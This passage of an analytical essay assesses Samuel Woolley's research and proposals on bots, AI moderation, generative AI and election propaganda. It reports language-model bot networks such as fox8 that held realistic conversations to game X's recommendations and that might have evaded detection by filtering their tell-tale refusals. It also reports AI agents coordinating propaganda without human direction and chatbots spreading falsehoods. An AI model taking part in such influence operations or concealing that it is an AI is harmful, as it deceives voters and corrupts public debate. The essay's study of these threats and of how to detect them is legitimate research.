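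Tai Nalon, director of the Brazilian fact-checking project Aos Fatos, had fewer reservations. "I think artificial intelligence is the only way to tackle misinformation," she said in a report quoted in Art of the Prank's *The Best Defense Against a Bad Guy With a Bot*. She wanted fact-checkers to build bots for social media and WhatsApp because Brazilians were getting their news there. A bot that answers only people who ask it a question would pass the test above, but one that replies uninvited to every false post might not.

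### The problem of volume

The strongest objection to Woolley is that there is too much material for people to review. Facebook had about 2.3 billion users when Schroepfer called AI the only way. According to Fortune, AI helped the company put warnings on more than 180 million pieces of content in the United States between 1 March 2020 and election day, or about 725,000 a day. Reviewing each piece for one minute would take about 1,500 people working eight hours a day without days off. At half an hour each, which is still quick for checking a fact, it would take about 45,000. Those figures leave out the much larger number of posts that people would have to read to find the ones that needed a warning.

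Woolley proposed combining human labour with AI. A researcher who gave evidence to Canada's parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca, described one way to do this, in which community members point out examples of disinformation and researchers use them to train a model that looks for new sources. The researcher nonetheless concluded, like Schroepfer, that the work "has to be done with the help of AI".

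This arrangement deals with the objection about volume, but software still makes most of the individual decisions. Facebook employed human moderators too, so the disagreement was largely about how much people should decide and how much the company should disclose. Woolley asked for "clarity and openness" about the use of AI, but did not say which decisions he would reserve for people.

In March 2020, the pandemic forced Facebook to send its moderators home and rely on AI with much less human help. First Draft reported that, as a result, there was more child pornography on the platform and news articles were wrongly marked as spam. Some users temporarily could not appeal. This supports Woolley's view that people are needed, although it was an emergency rather than a planned trial, and it involved the software of 2020.

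### How the premises have aged

Some propaganda bots now use AI, so the claim that they do not is out of date. The makers of Botometer, writing on ArcaMax, describe a network on X called fox8 whose accounts used a language model to hold realistic conversations with one another and with people. This activity manipulated X's recommendation algorithm into showing their posts more widely, and the accounts gained large followings. Other operations mix people and software, such as a Russian one described by Naughton, which had nearly 1,000 accounts that posed as Americans.

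But much of the work is still crude. According to the newsletter *The robots are trying to destroy democracy, but first, a typo*, the research firm Graphika found that most of the content from Russian and Chinese state campaigns was simple "AI slop", including fake news sites with AI prompts accidentally left in their headlines. The newsletter also reports a University of Southern California study in which AI agents coordinated propaganda without human direction. That study shows what is possible, whereas Graphika examined what governments had actually put online. Woolley's observation that propagandists use blunt methods has therefore held up better than his observation that they don't use AI.

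His premise about adaptation has held up best, at least for detecting bots. Botometer could not distinguish the fox8 accounts from human ones. Some were recognizable as bots because they posted a chatbot's stock refusal, beginning "As an AI language model", but the researchers point out that a better programmer would have filtered those posts out. Kai-Cheng Yang, who studied such accounts, also tried OpenAI's tool for detecting AI-written text, which OpenAI later withdrew. The tool made many errors and rated some human writing as more bot-like than the writing of known bots, according to *Kai-Cheng Yang: The Social Bots are Coming*.

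Newer work is more encouraging than that early detector. Roberts and Krykoniuk (2026), in *AI is making disinformation harder to spot*, report a new way to detect it. The two linguists focus on comments that seem off topic but drag a discussion into a divisive political argument. If their method becomes widely used, it will give propagandists a reason to write differently, as earlier detectors did.

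Woolley's scepticism about AI has held up less well when the task is checking whether a claim is true. In 2019, Axios' *Machine learning can't flag false news, new studies show* reported MIT research in which machines were very good at recognising machine-written text but could not tell true stories from false ones. Since then, machine-written text has become harder to recognise, while AI has become useful for checking facts. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology found that AI could help counter election misinformation as fast as false narratives spread (Savat, 2026, *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*).

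Fact-checking is also harder to evade by changing tactics. A bot can escape a detector by changing its posting pattern, but rewording a false election date does not make it true. Propagandists can still avoid checkable claims, and the off-topic comments that interest Roberts and Krykoniuk may contain nothing to correct.

Community Notes, the system X uses to attach corrections to posts, is close to the combination Woolley wanted. Renee DiResta, a researcher of online influence, built an AI program that writes these notes for the 2026 midterm elections. She explains in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that a note appears only after enough raters with differing perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate. Software can therefore draft any number of corrections but cannot publish them itself. A published note is attached to the false post, so it also avoids the problem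 with counter-bots that flood a hashtag. The raters may become the new bottleneck, and DiResta warns that "consensus has its limits". People with different views may never agree on contested political claims.

Her account also supports Woolley's concern about who controls defensive tools. X runs the six AI programs that dominate note-writing, and DiResta writes that X's owner often amplifies election conspiracy theories. Although this doesn't show that X has skewed the notes, one company now supplies much of the automated correction on its own platform, which is a good reason for the openness Woolley asked for.

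General-purpose chatbots pose a related risk because people use them to check the news. La Nación's *Los chatbots, ¿fábricas de noticias falsas?*, a column from October 2025, cites an audit by the news-rating company NewsGuard in which ten leading chatbots spread almost twice as many falsehoods on average as a year earlier. Companies have since replaced many of those models, so the rate may be out of date.

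None of this work tests whether the causes are social. But DiResta observes that publishing accurate information doesn't ensure that people see or believe it, particularly when they already think election officials and fact-checkers are lying. Correcting falsehoods faster won't do much to reduce that distrust.

### What he wanted instead

Woolley argued in *Wired* in March 2020 that platforms should pay for the harm. In the *Texas Observer*'s "The Internet Broke Democracy. To Fix It, Design for Human Rights", he explained how payment should fit with competition law. He called the large platforms monopolies, but feared that politicians would break them up before holding them to account. He wanted the companies to provide "serious monetary compensation" and hand over data first, so that they could not escape responsibility when they lost their subsidiaries.

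One objection is that liability would encourage the automated moderation Woolley distrusted. A company that is liable for the misinformation it leaves up, but not for the legitimate posts it deletes, will delete whatever looks doubtful, and with billions of users it will use software to do so. Menczer had already warned Marketplace that removing accounts too aggressively was risky because platforms often faced accusations of political bias.

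Woolley did not address this problem in the Texas Observer interview, but one of his proposals in The Economist partly avoids it. He called for laws that more clearly prohibit platforms from selling advertisements that target minority groups with political misinformation. Platforms take money for advertisements and can inspect them before publication, so it is easier to justify making platforms liable for advertisements than for everything users post. Someone would still have to decide what counts as misinformation.

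The other protections he proposed for these groups are harder to reconcile with his doubts about AI. He wanted platforms to give them safe, moderated spaces and to police public forums "more vigorously" for hate speech and information operations. He also criticised companies for acting case by case, when the press took an interest. Platforms cannot systematically police forums with billions of users without extensive automated detection, so this remedy depends on the technology he said deserved only limited trust.

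Woolley also wanted companies to change how they build platforms. He told Factal that technology companies had used talk of ethics "to obfuscate", and that designers should start from human rights, which he considered less open to interpretation. Yet he himself designed the Ethical Operating System with the game designer Jane McGonigal, a set of guidelines and prompts to make developers think about possible harms before and while they build a product, and when they launch it. Starting from human rights still requires judgement, because freedom of expression and protection from abuse often conflict in content moderation. Woolley urged support for technology workers trying to organise, and for programmes to train engineers to work in the public interest.

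Woolley proposed education and journalism to address the social causes. He told The Economist that schools should teach critical thinking and that media literacy should address sources of polarisation such as trauma and the need to belong. He wanted much more money for independent news. He also asked readers to finish an article before sharing it and to have difficult conversations with people close to them, because, he told Factal, "that's how minds actually get changed". These measures would take years, and he cited no evidence in either interview that they reduce the spread of propaganda.

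He based his proposals in the Knight Foundation essay on what campaign operatives had told him. He wanted stricter disclosure rules for political text messages that volunteers send through apps that automate nearly everything except pressing "send". He wrote that undisclosed payments to influencers were a serious problem for regulators, and he asked how platforms could enforce any rule when the money changed hands elsewhere. He also wrote that governments needed to protect people from manipulation on encrypted apps without dismantling the encryption that people under repressive governments rely on, but he left open how they could do it.

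## Generative AI and the change in his message

Woolley was reporting other people's forecasts of persuasive bots five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2017 he and Marina Gorbis, a colleague at the Institute for the Future, wrote in the *Guardian* about a recent roundtable on AI and democracy. According to an extract on Boing Boing, technology experts there predicted that bots would become "more persuasive, more emotional and more personalized", hold real conversations, and use data on people's behaviour to learn how to provoke emotional responses. The extract gives no date by which the experts expected this to happen, so their forecast would have been hard to prove wrong.

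In 2020 Woolley told The Economist that machine-learning bots were "starting to emerge" in online discussions of contentious political events, and that armies of bots and human supporters that drove up "likes" were becoming less effective. He gave no measurements for either trend. The second remark is surprising because his theory of manufactured consensus depends on inflated numbers, and in 2023 he was still telling interviewers that fake accounts could push a topic into the trending lists. That March he appeared in an Associated Press story headlined "Thousands of pro-Trump bots are attacking DeSantis, Haley".

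### From bots to people

The titles of Woolley's commentary pieces show how his subject changed. Nine of the 16 pieces he lists for 2016 to 2018 mention bots in the title, but none of the 42 from 2019 to 2024 do. The newer titles refer to "nanoinfluencers" (*Wired*, August 2020), encrypted messaging apps (Brookings, May 2020) and Cambodian troll armies (*New York Times*, July 2023). AI first appears in a title in July 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's release.

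In the interview *Samuel Woolley on Manufacturing Consensus* (Hendrix, 2023), Woolley defined partisan nano-influencers as people with fewer than about 10,000 followers and a very specific audience. He had described these paid posters in 2020, and now added that campaigns tell them which scripts and hashtags to use. He called their use the "logical next step" after bots. A platform can delete a bot with little argument about free speech, but removing a paid influencer is more contentious because the influencer is a real person who may believe what they post.

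Messaging apps also changed the problem. Woolley told Hendrix that volunteers for India's ruling party, the BJP, use racks of phones to post in WhatsApp groups they have joined. In an essay in Digital Technology for Democracy Lab's *Visual Generative AI and Propaganda* (2025), he wrote that this works because people expect privacy in such chats and tend to know and trust the other members. If a party worker posts a false story in a neighbourhood group and a member forwards it to her cousin, the cousin receives it from family. Stories also move between private chats and public platforms, often losing their context.

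The evidence for this work is harder to check than the evidence about bots, because nobody outside an encrypted chat can count its messages, whereas other researchers could dispute the Oxford team's tweet counts. Woolley's essay draws on more than 150 interviews over six years, many of them with people who produce propaganda. He told Hendrix that his informants bragged a lot, and the claim that the BJP is present in "millions of groups" is their own.

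### The democratization of propaganda

Woolley's book *Manufacturing Consensus* (2023) is about the people who run online propaganda campaigns. Its title adapts *Manufacturing Consent*, Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's book on how powerful interests shape the news. Woolley writes of "the democratization of propaganda", by which he meant that small groups can now spread propaganda that used to come mainly from governments, armies and large companies, because few others could reach a mass audience. He called the phrase "tongue in cheek" in a March 2023 episode of the Democracy Paradox podcast, *Samuel Woolley on Bots, Artificial Intelligence, and Digital Propaganda*. People who cannot write code can automate an account with a service such as If This Then That, which links apps together.

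His main example was the 2010 special election for a Senate seat in Massachusetts. A Tea Party group in Iowa built automated accounts that accused the Democratic candidate, Martha Coakley, of being anti-Catholic. News organisations repeated the accusation, and she lost. The case shows that a small group in another state could get its message into the news, but not that the message caused her defeat.

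The phrase describes access to the tools better than power. Few organisations could staff the BJP's WhatsApp network, even though anyone can automate an account. Woolley noted a move back towards elites when Twitter, under Elon Musk, began charging for access to its programming interface.

### What he thought generative AI would change

On the podcast, Woolley said that an AI bot can learn from what people say to it and write new messages, while a simpler bot has a fixed stock of phrases. A simple bot with 1,000 messages that posts every 15 minutes will use them all in under 11 days and then have to repeat itself, which makes it easier to catch.

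Woolley was calm about ChatGPT in early 2023. He told Hendrix that it had not surprised him because he knew Silicon Valley had been working on such systems. On the podcast he called it sophisticated but very expensive to run, poor at sarcasm and humour, and recognizable by its "detectable tells". However, OpenAI paid the running costs, and a propagandist could use the chatbot for free. Problems with detecting the fox8 network's output and with OpenAI's own detector later showed that the tells were less reliable than he had suggested.

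By 2024, Woolley was less confident that people could spot the software. In *Self-Regulation Won't Prevent Problematic Political Uses of Generative AI* (2024), he and Inga Trauthig, head of research at his Texas lab, asked whether voters would always know when they were speaking to a robot and answered "Probably not." A developer they call Ilya, who makes AI for campaigns, told them that generated voices already sounded almost exactly human.

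His team's interviews with 20 political technology vendors, consultants and other experts also changed Woolley's view of what generative AI was useful for. In October 2024, he reported in *To Overcome AI-Enabled Propaganda, Support Communities Already Fighting It* that AI's greatest impact was in "cultural and linguistic mimicry", the ability to sound like a member of the group a campaign wants to influence. For example, a campaign addressing five local issues in eight language communities would need 40 versions of its message. Writing them used to require people who knew each language and place, but a model can draft them all in an afternoon.

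This is plausible, but some of the interviewees sell the tools they praised. Woolley warned in the same article that it is hard to tell real uses of AI from "wishful marketing". He reported no test of whether the imitations fooled or persuaded anyone.

Woolley thought much would stay the same. People still build the bots and decide what they promote. Campaigns still target minority and immigrant communities, which had faced voter suppression propaganda for centuries before social media. He therefore called AI disinformation "only part of the problem", which is close to what he had said about polarisation in 2020.

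### His proposals of 2024

In their July 2024 Lawfare article, Woolley and Trauthig argued that the makers and users of political AI would not police themselves. Most of their interviewees claimed to follow unwritten rules against spreading falsehoods, misleading people about how to vote, or hiding the use of AI from the people they contacted. But they disagreed about what the rules allowed. Some were excited about AI avatars that could speak for a candidate, while others thought them misleading. Nobody enforced the rules, and many interviewees felt they had to use AI because their competitors would.

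Company policies also had gaps. OpenAI barred the use of ChatGPT for campaigning, but Robert Kennedy's presidential campaign built a chatbot with connected technology from Microsoft. Soon after the article appeared, Musk shared a video with AI-generated audio of Kamala Harris. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he left out the parody label its creator had used, apparently breaching his own platform's policy.

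However, CDT (2025), a digital-rights group that also interviewed campaign professionals, concluded that company policies had helped prevent malicious uses of AI in the 2024 campaign. It also said those norms were now breaking down. This suggests self-regulation worked better in 2024 than Woolley and Trauthig expected, but that they were right not to depend on it.

They wanted Congress to pass two bills, one to require disclaimers on political messages substantially generated by AI and one to ban "materially deceptive" AI-made political advertisements. The main objection to the second bill is constitutional. The First Amendment generally permits lying in political advertisements, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Could Still Wreck the Presidential Election*. A scholar quoted in First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?* called the protection for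 false campaign speech "really, really strong". Reason warned that vague definitions could also outlaw memes and comedy sketches.

Woolley and Trauthig partly anticipated this. They suggested that regulators could avoid partisan disputes over truth by focusing on conduct that is already illegal, such as voter suppression, and they preferred penalties for specific harms to a ban on AI in politics. That narrower proposal is easier to defend, but it would not cover most misleading advertisements. In August 2026, *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, published in The Regulatory Review, reported that the United States still had no comprehensive legal framework for AI-powered bot farms.

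In September 2024 Woolley turned to the public for help with AI risks in *We Can Harness Digital Citizenship to Confront AI Risks*, an article written with Santana and Trauthig for the Centre for International Governance Innovation. Digital citizenship may include learning to recognise fakes, but the experimental evidence on that skill is discouraging. In the Virginia collection, the psychologist Sophie Nightingale describes a study in which 315 people judged whether faces were real or AI-generated. They were right 48.2 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. A second group received brief training and feedback after each image, and was right only 59 percent of the time. Propagandists who once used the same stock photo for hundreds of accounts can now give each account a different AI-generated face. Other skills, such as checking who posted a claim, may be easier to teach.

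In his October article for the same think tank, Woolley asked governments to fund communities that already fight disinformation. Groups of Brazilian, Chinese, Cuban, Filipino and other Americans had built their own fact-checking and media literacy projects, and their members repeatedly told his team that they lacked money. Woolley wanted public funds to bring the groups together so they could compare methods and others could adapt them. He thought that if Silicon Valley had a role, it should be to provide funding.

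He conceded that these communities should not have to do all the work. Governments are also unreliable sponsors for this kind of project, because a group that corrects a candidate's claims may lose its grant if that candidate wins. One of his examples of disinformation was the Republican presidential nominee's false claim that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets. He called the groups' work "particularly effective" but gave no measurements.

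### Rules for messaging apps

Later that month, Woolley joined Olaizola Rosenblat and Trauthig, in *Political Propaganda Runs Wild on Messaging Apps*, to address a question he had left open in 2020: how to limit manipulation on encrypted apps without weakening encryption. They proposed four changes:

- Apps should separate private messaging from broadcasting and encrypt only the messaging.
- They should limit how many accounts a person can create and how quickly.
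- During elections, only verified channels and vetted businesses should be able to broadcast on a large scale.
- Users should have fact-checking tools inside the app, such as tiplines and reverse image search.

The first proposal is the most persuasive. Telegram allows groups of up to 200,000 people, and according to the article, so many could hardly gather unnoticed anywhere else. An app could treat such a group as a public forum and still protect a dissident's chat with a few friends.

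The article also claims that the propagandists' tactics often succeed, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Covert Campaigns* (2024), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights study behind the claim, surveyed more than 4,500 app users in nine countries. Of these, 62 percent had received political content on the apps, and 52 percent of those who had received it from strangers said that it had influenced their opinions significantly or somewhat. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and the figures cover political content in general, including honest campaigning.

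The restrictions may protect whoever is already powerful. Woolley told Hendrix in 2023 that, according to his lab's interviewees, WhatsApp's limits on forwarding helped the BJP. The party already had workers inside the groups, so it did not need to forward anything, while a new rival did. Verification has a similar weakness. Rodrigo Duterte's government in the Philippines built an audience of more than two million on Viber, another messaging app, and its channels would presumably pass any identity check. Verification doesn't reliably stop impostors either, since the article itself describes a fake news channel in Mexico that WhatsApp had verified.

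The proposals also relied on companies to act, only three months after Woolley and Trauthig argued that self-regulation would fail. One of his co-authors has since moved towards favouring regulation. *Disinformation on Private Messaging Platforms Requires New Regulatory Approach* (Zuegel and Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) calls on policymakers to pay more attention to private platforms.

### AI in the 2024 elections

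Woolley's Lawfare article was more cautious about the coming election than its title. The most common uses of AI his interviewees described were "mundane", chiefly behind-the-scenes data analysis. Consultants on federal campaigns were reluctant to use AI to communicate with voters and were waiting to see what worked in local races. One interviewee, Craig, expected only a "beta version" of the worst abuses in 2024 and the full version in 2026. In October, Woolley appeared in a story in the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* with a headline that called AI's impact on elections uncertain.

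This caution largely proved justified in the election. In the Virginia collection, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff write that no deepfake decided the US result. Most seemed to be satire or entertainment, and many of the most prominent ones flattered politicians instead of attacking them. Some were serious, including a fake recording of Joe Biden that gave false information about voting. A researcher interviewed by BMZ Digital.Global similarly concluded that isolated AI incidents did not sway elections in Mexico, India, South Africa, the United States, France and Germany, though AI did make personalised propaganda cheap to produce in bulk.

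The Schiffs warn against concluding that the danger was imaginary. New state laws, pressure on platforms and public attention may have discouraged some deepfakes, and we can't know what would have happened without them. AI was also being used covertly. In July 2024 the US Justice Department disrupted a Kremlin-backed bot farm that used AI-generated personas posing as Americans, including "Sue Williamson" and "Ricardo Abbott", to post pro-Russian opinions on X.

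Woolley's essay in the same collection is less restrained than his Lawfare article. He writes that propagandists increasingly use AI-generated images and video to expand and target their campaigns, and that these visuals play an important role on messaging apps. He may be right, and a survey of public platforms would miss what people share on those apps. But he gives no figures, and claims about hidden propaganda are hard to refute, so his account should not outweigh evidence from platforms researchers can observe.

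*Don't Panic Yet*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's assessment of AI and elections, lists "self-serving claims by industry, academia, and experts" among possible reasons for the skewed public discussion. Woolley's field is open to that suspicion because it depends on grants. His own commentary on the 2024 election gives the suspicion only limited support, because he reported that the most common uses of AI were ordinary ones.

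### Can AI persuade people?

The forecast that Woolley and Gorbis relayed in 2017 correctly predicted that bots would learn to converse, as the fox8 accounts showed. It is harder to establish whether these bots persuade anyone. In another experiment that Nightingale describes in the Digital Technology for Democracy Lab collection, participants rated AI-generated faces as more trustworthy than real ones. Such a face may make people more willing to listen to a fake account, but the participants only judged pictures, so the experiment did not test whether bots' political arguments persuade people.

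An AI system that does well in conversation will not necessarily influence voters in a campaign, because most people scrolling through a feed will not stop to talk at length with a stranger. Propagandists have to find a way to start the conversation.

Woolley told Hendrix that questions about whether propaganda changes votes were "unanswerable in the age of social media". That goes too far, since Eady and colleagues' study of Russian accounts in 2016 gave at least a partial answer. He preferred to study harm to particular groups, such as journalists whom troll armies had driven offline. Such harm deserves study too, but it is not a reason to stop studying votes.

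AI agents might also manufacture consensus without arguing with anyone. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder et al., 2026), a policy article in *Science*, warns that groups of AI agents could infiltrate communities, coordinate without human direction and fabricate the appearance of agreement. Each agent could write in its own style, so investigators could no longer rely on the identical messages that exposed Ruffini's 500 accounts. The article does not measure how many voters would follow a crowd of such agents.
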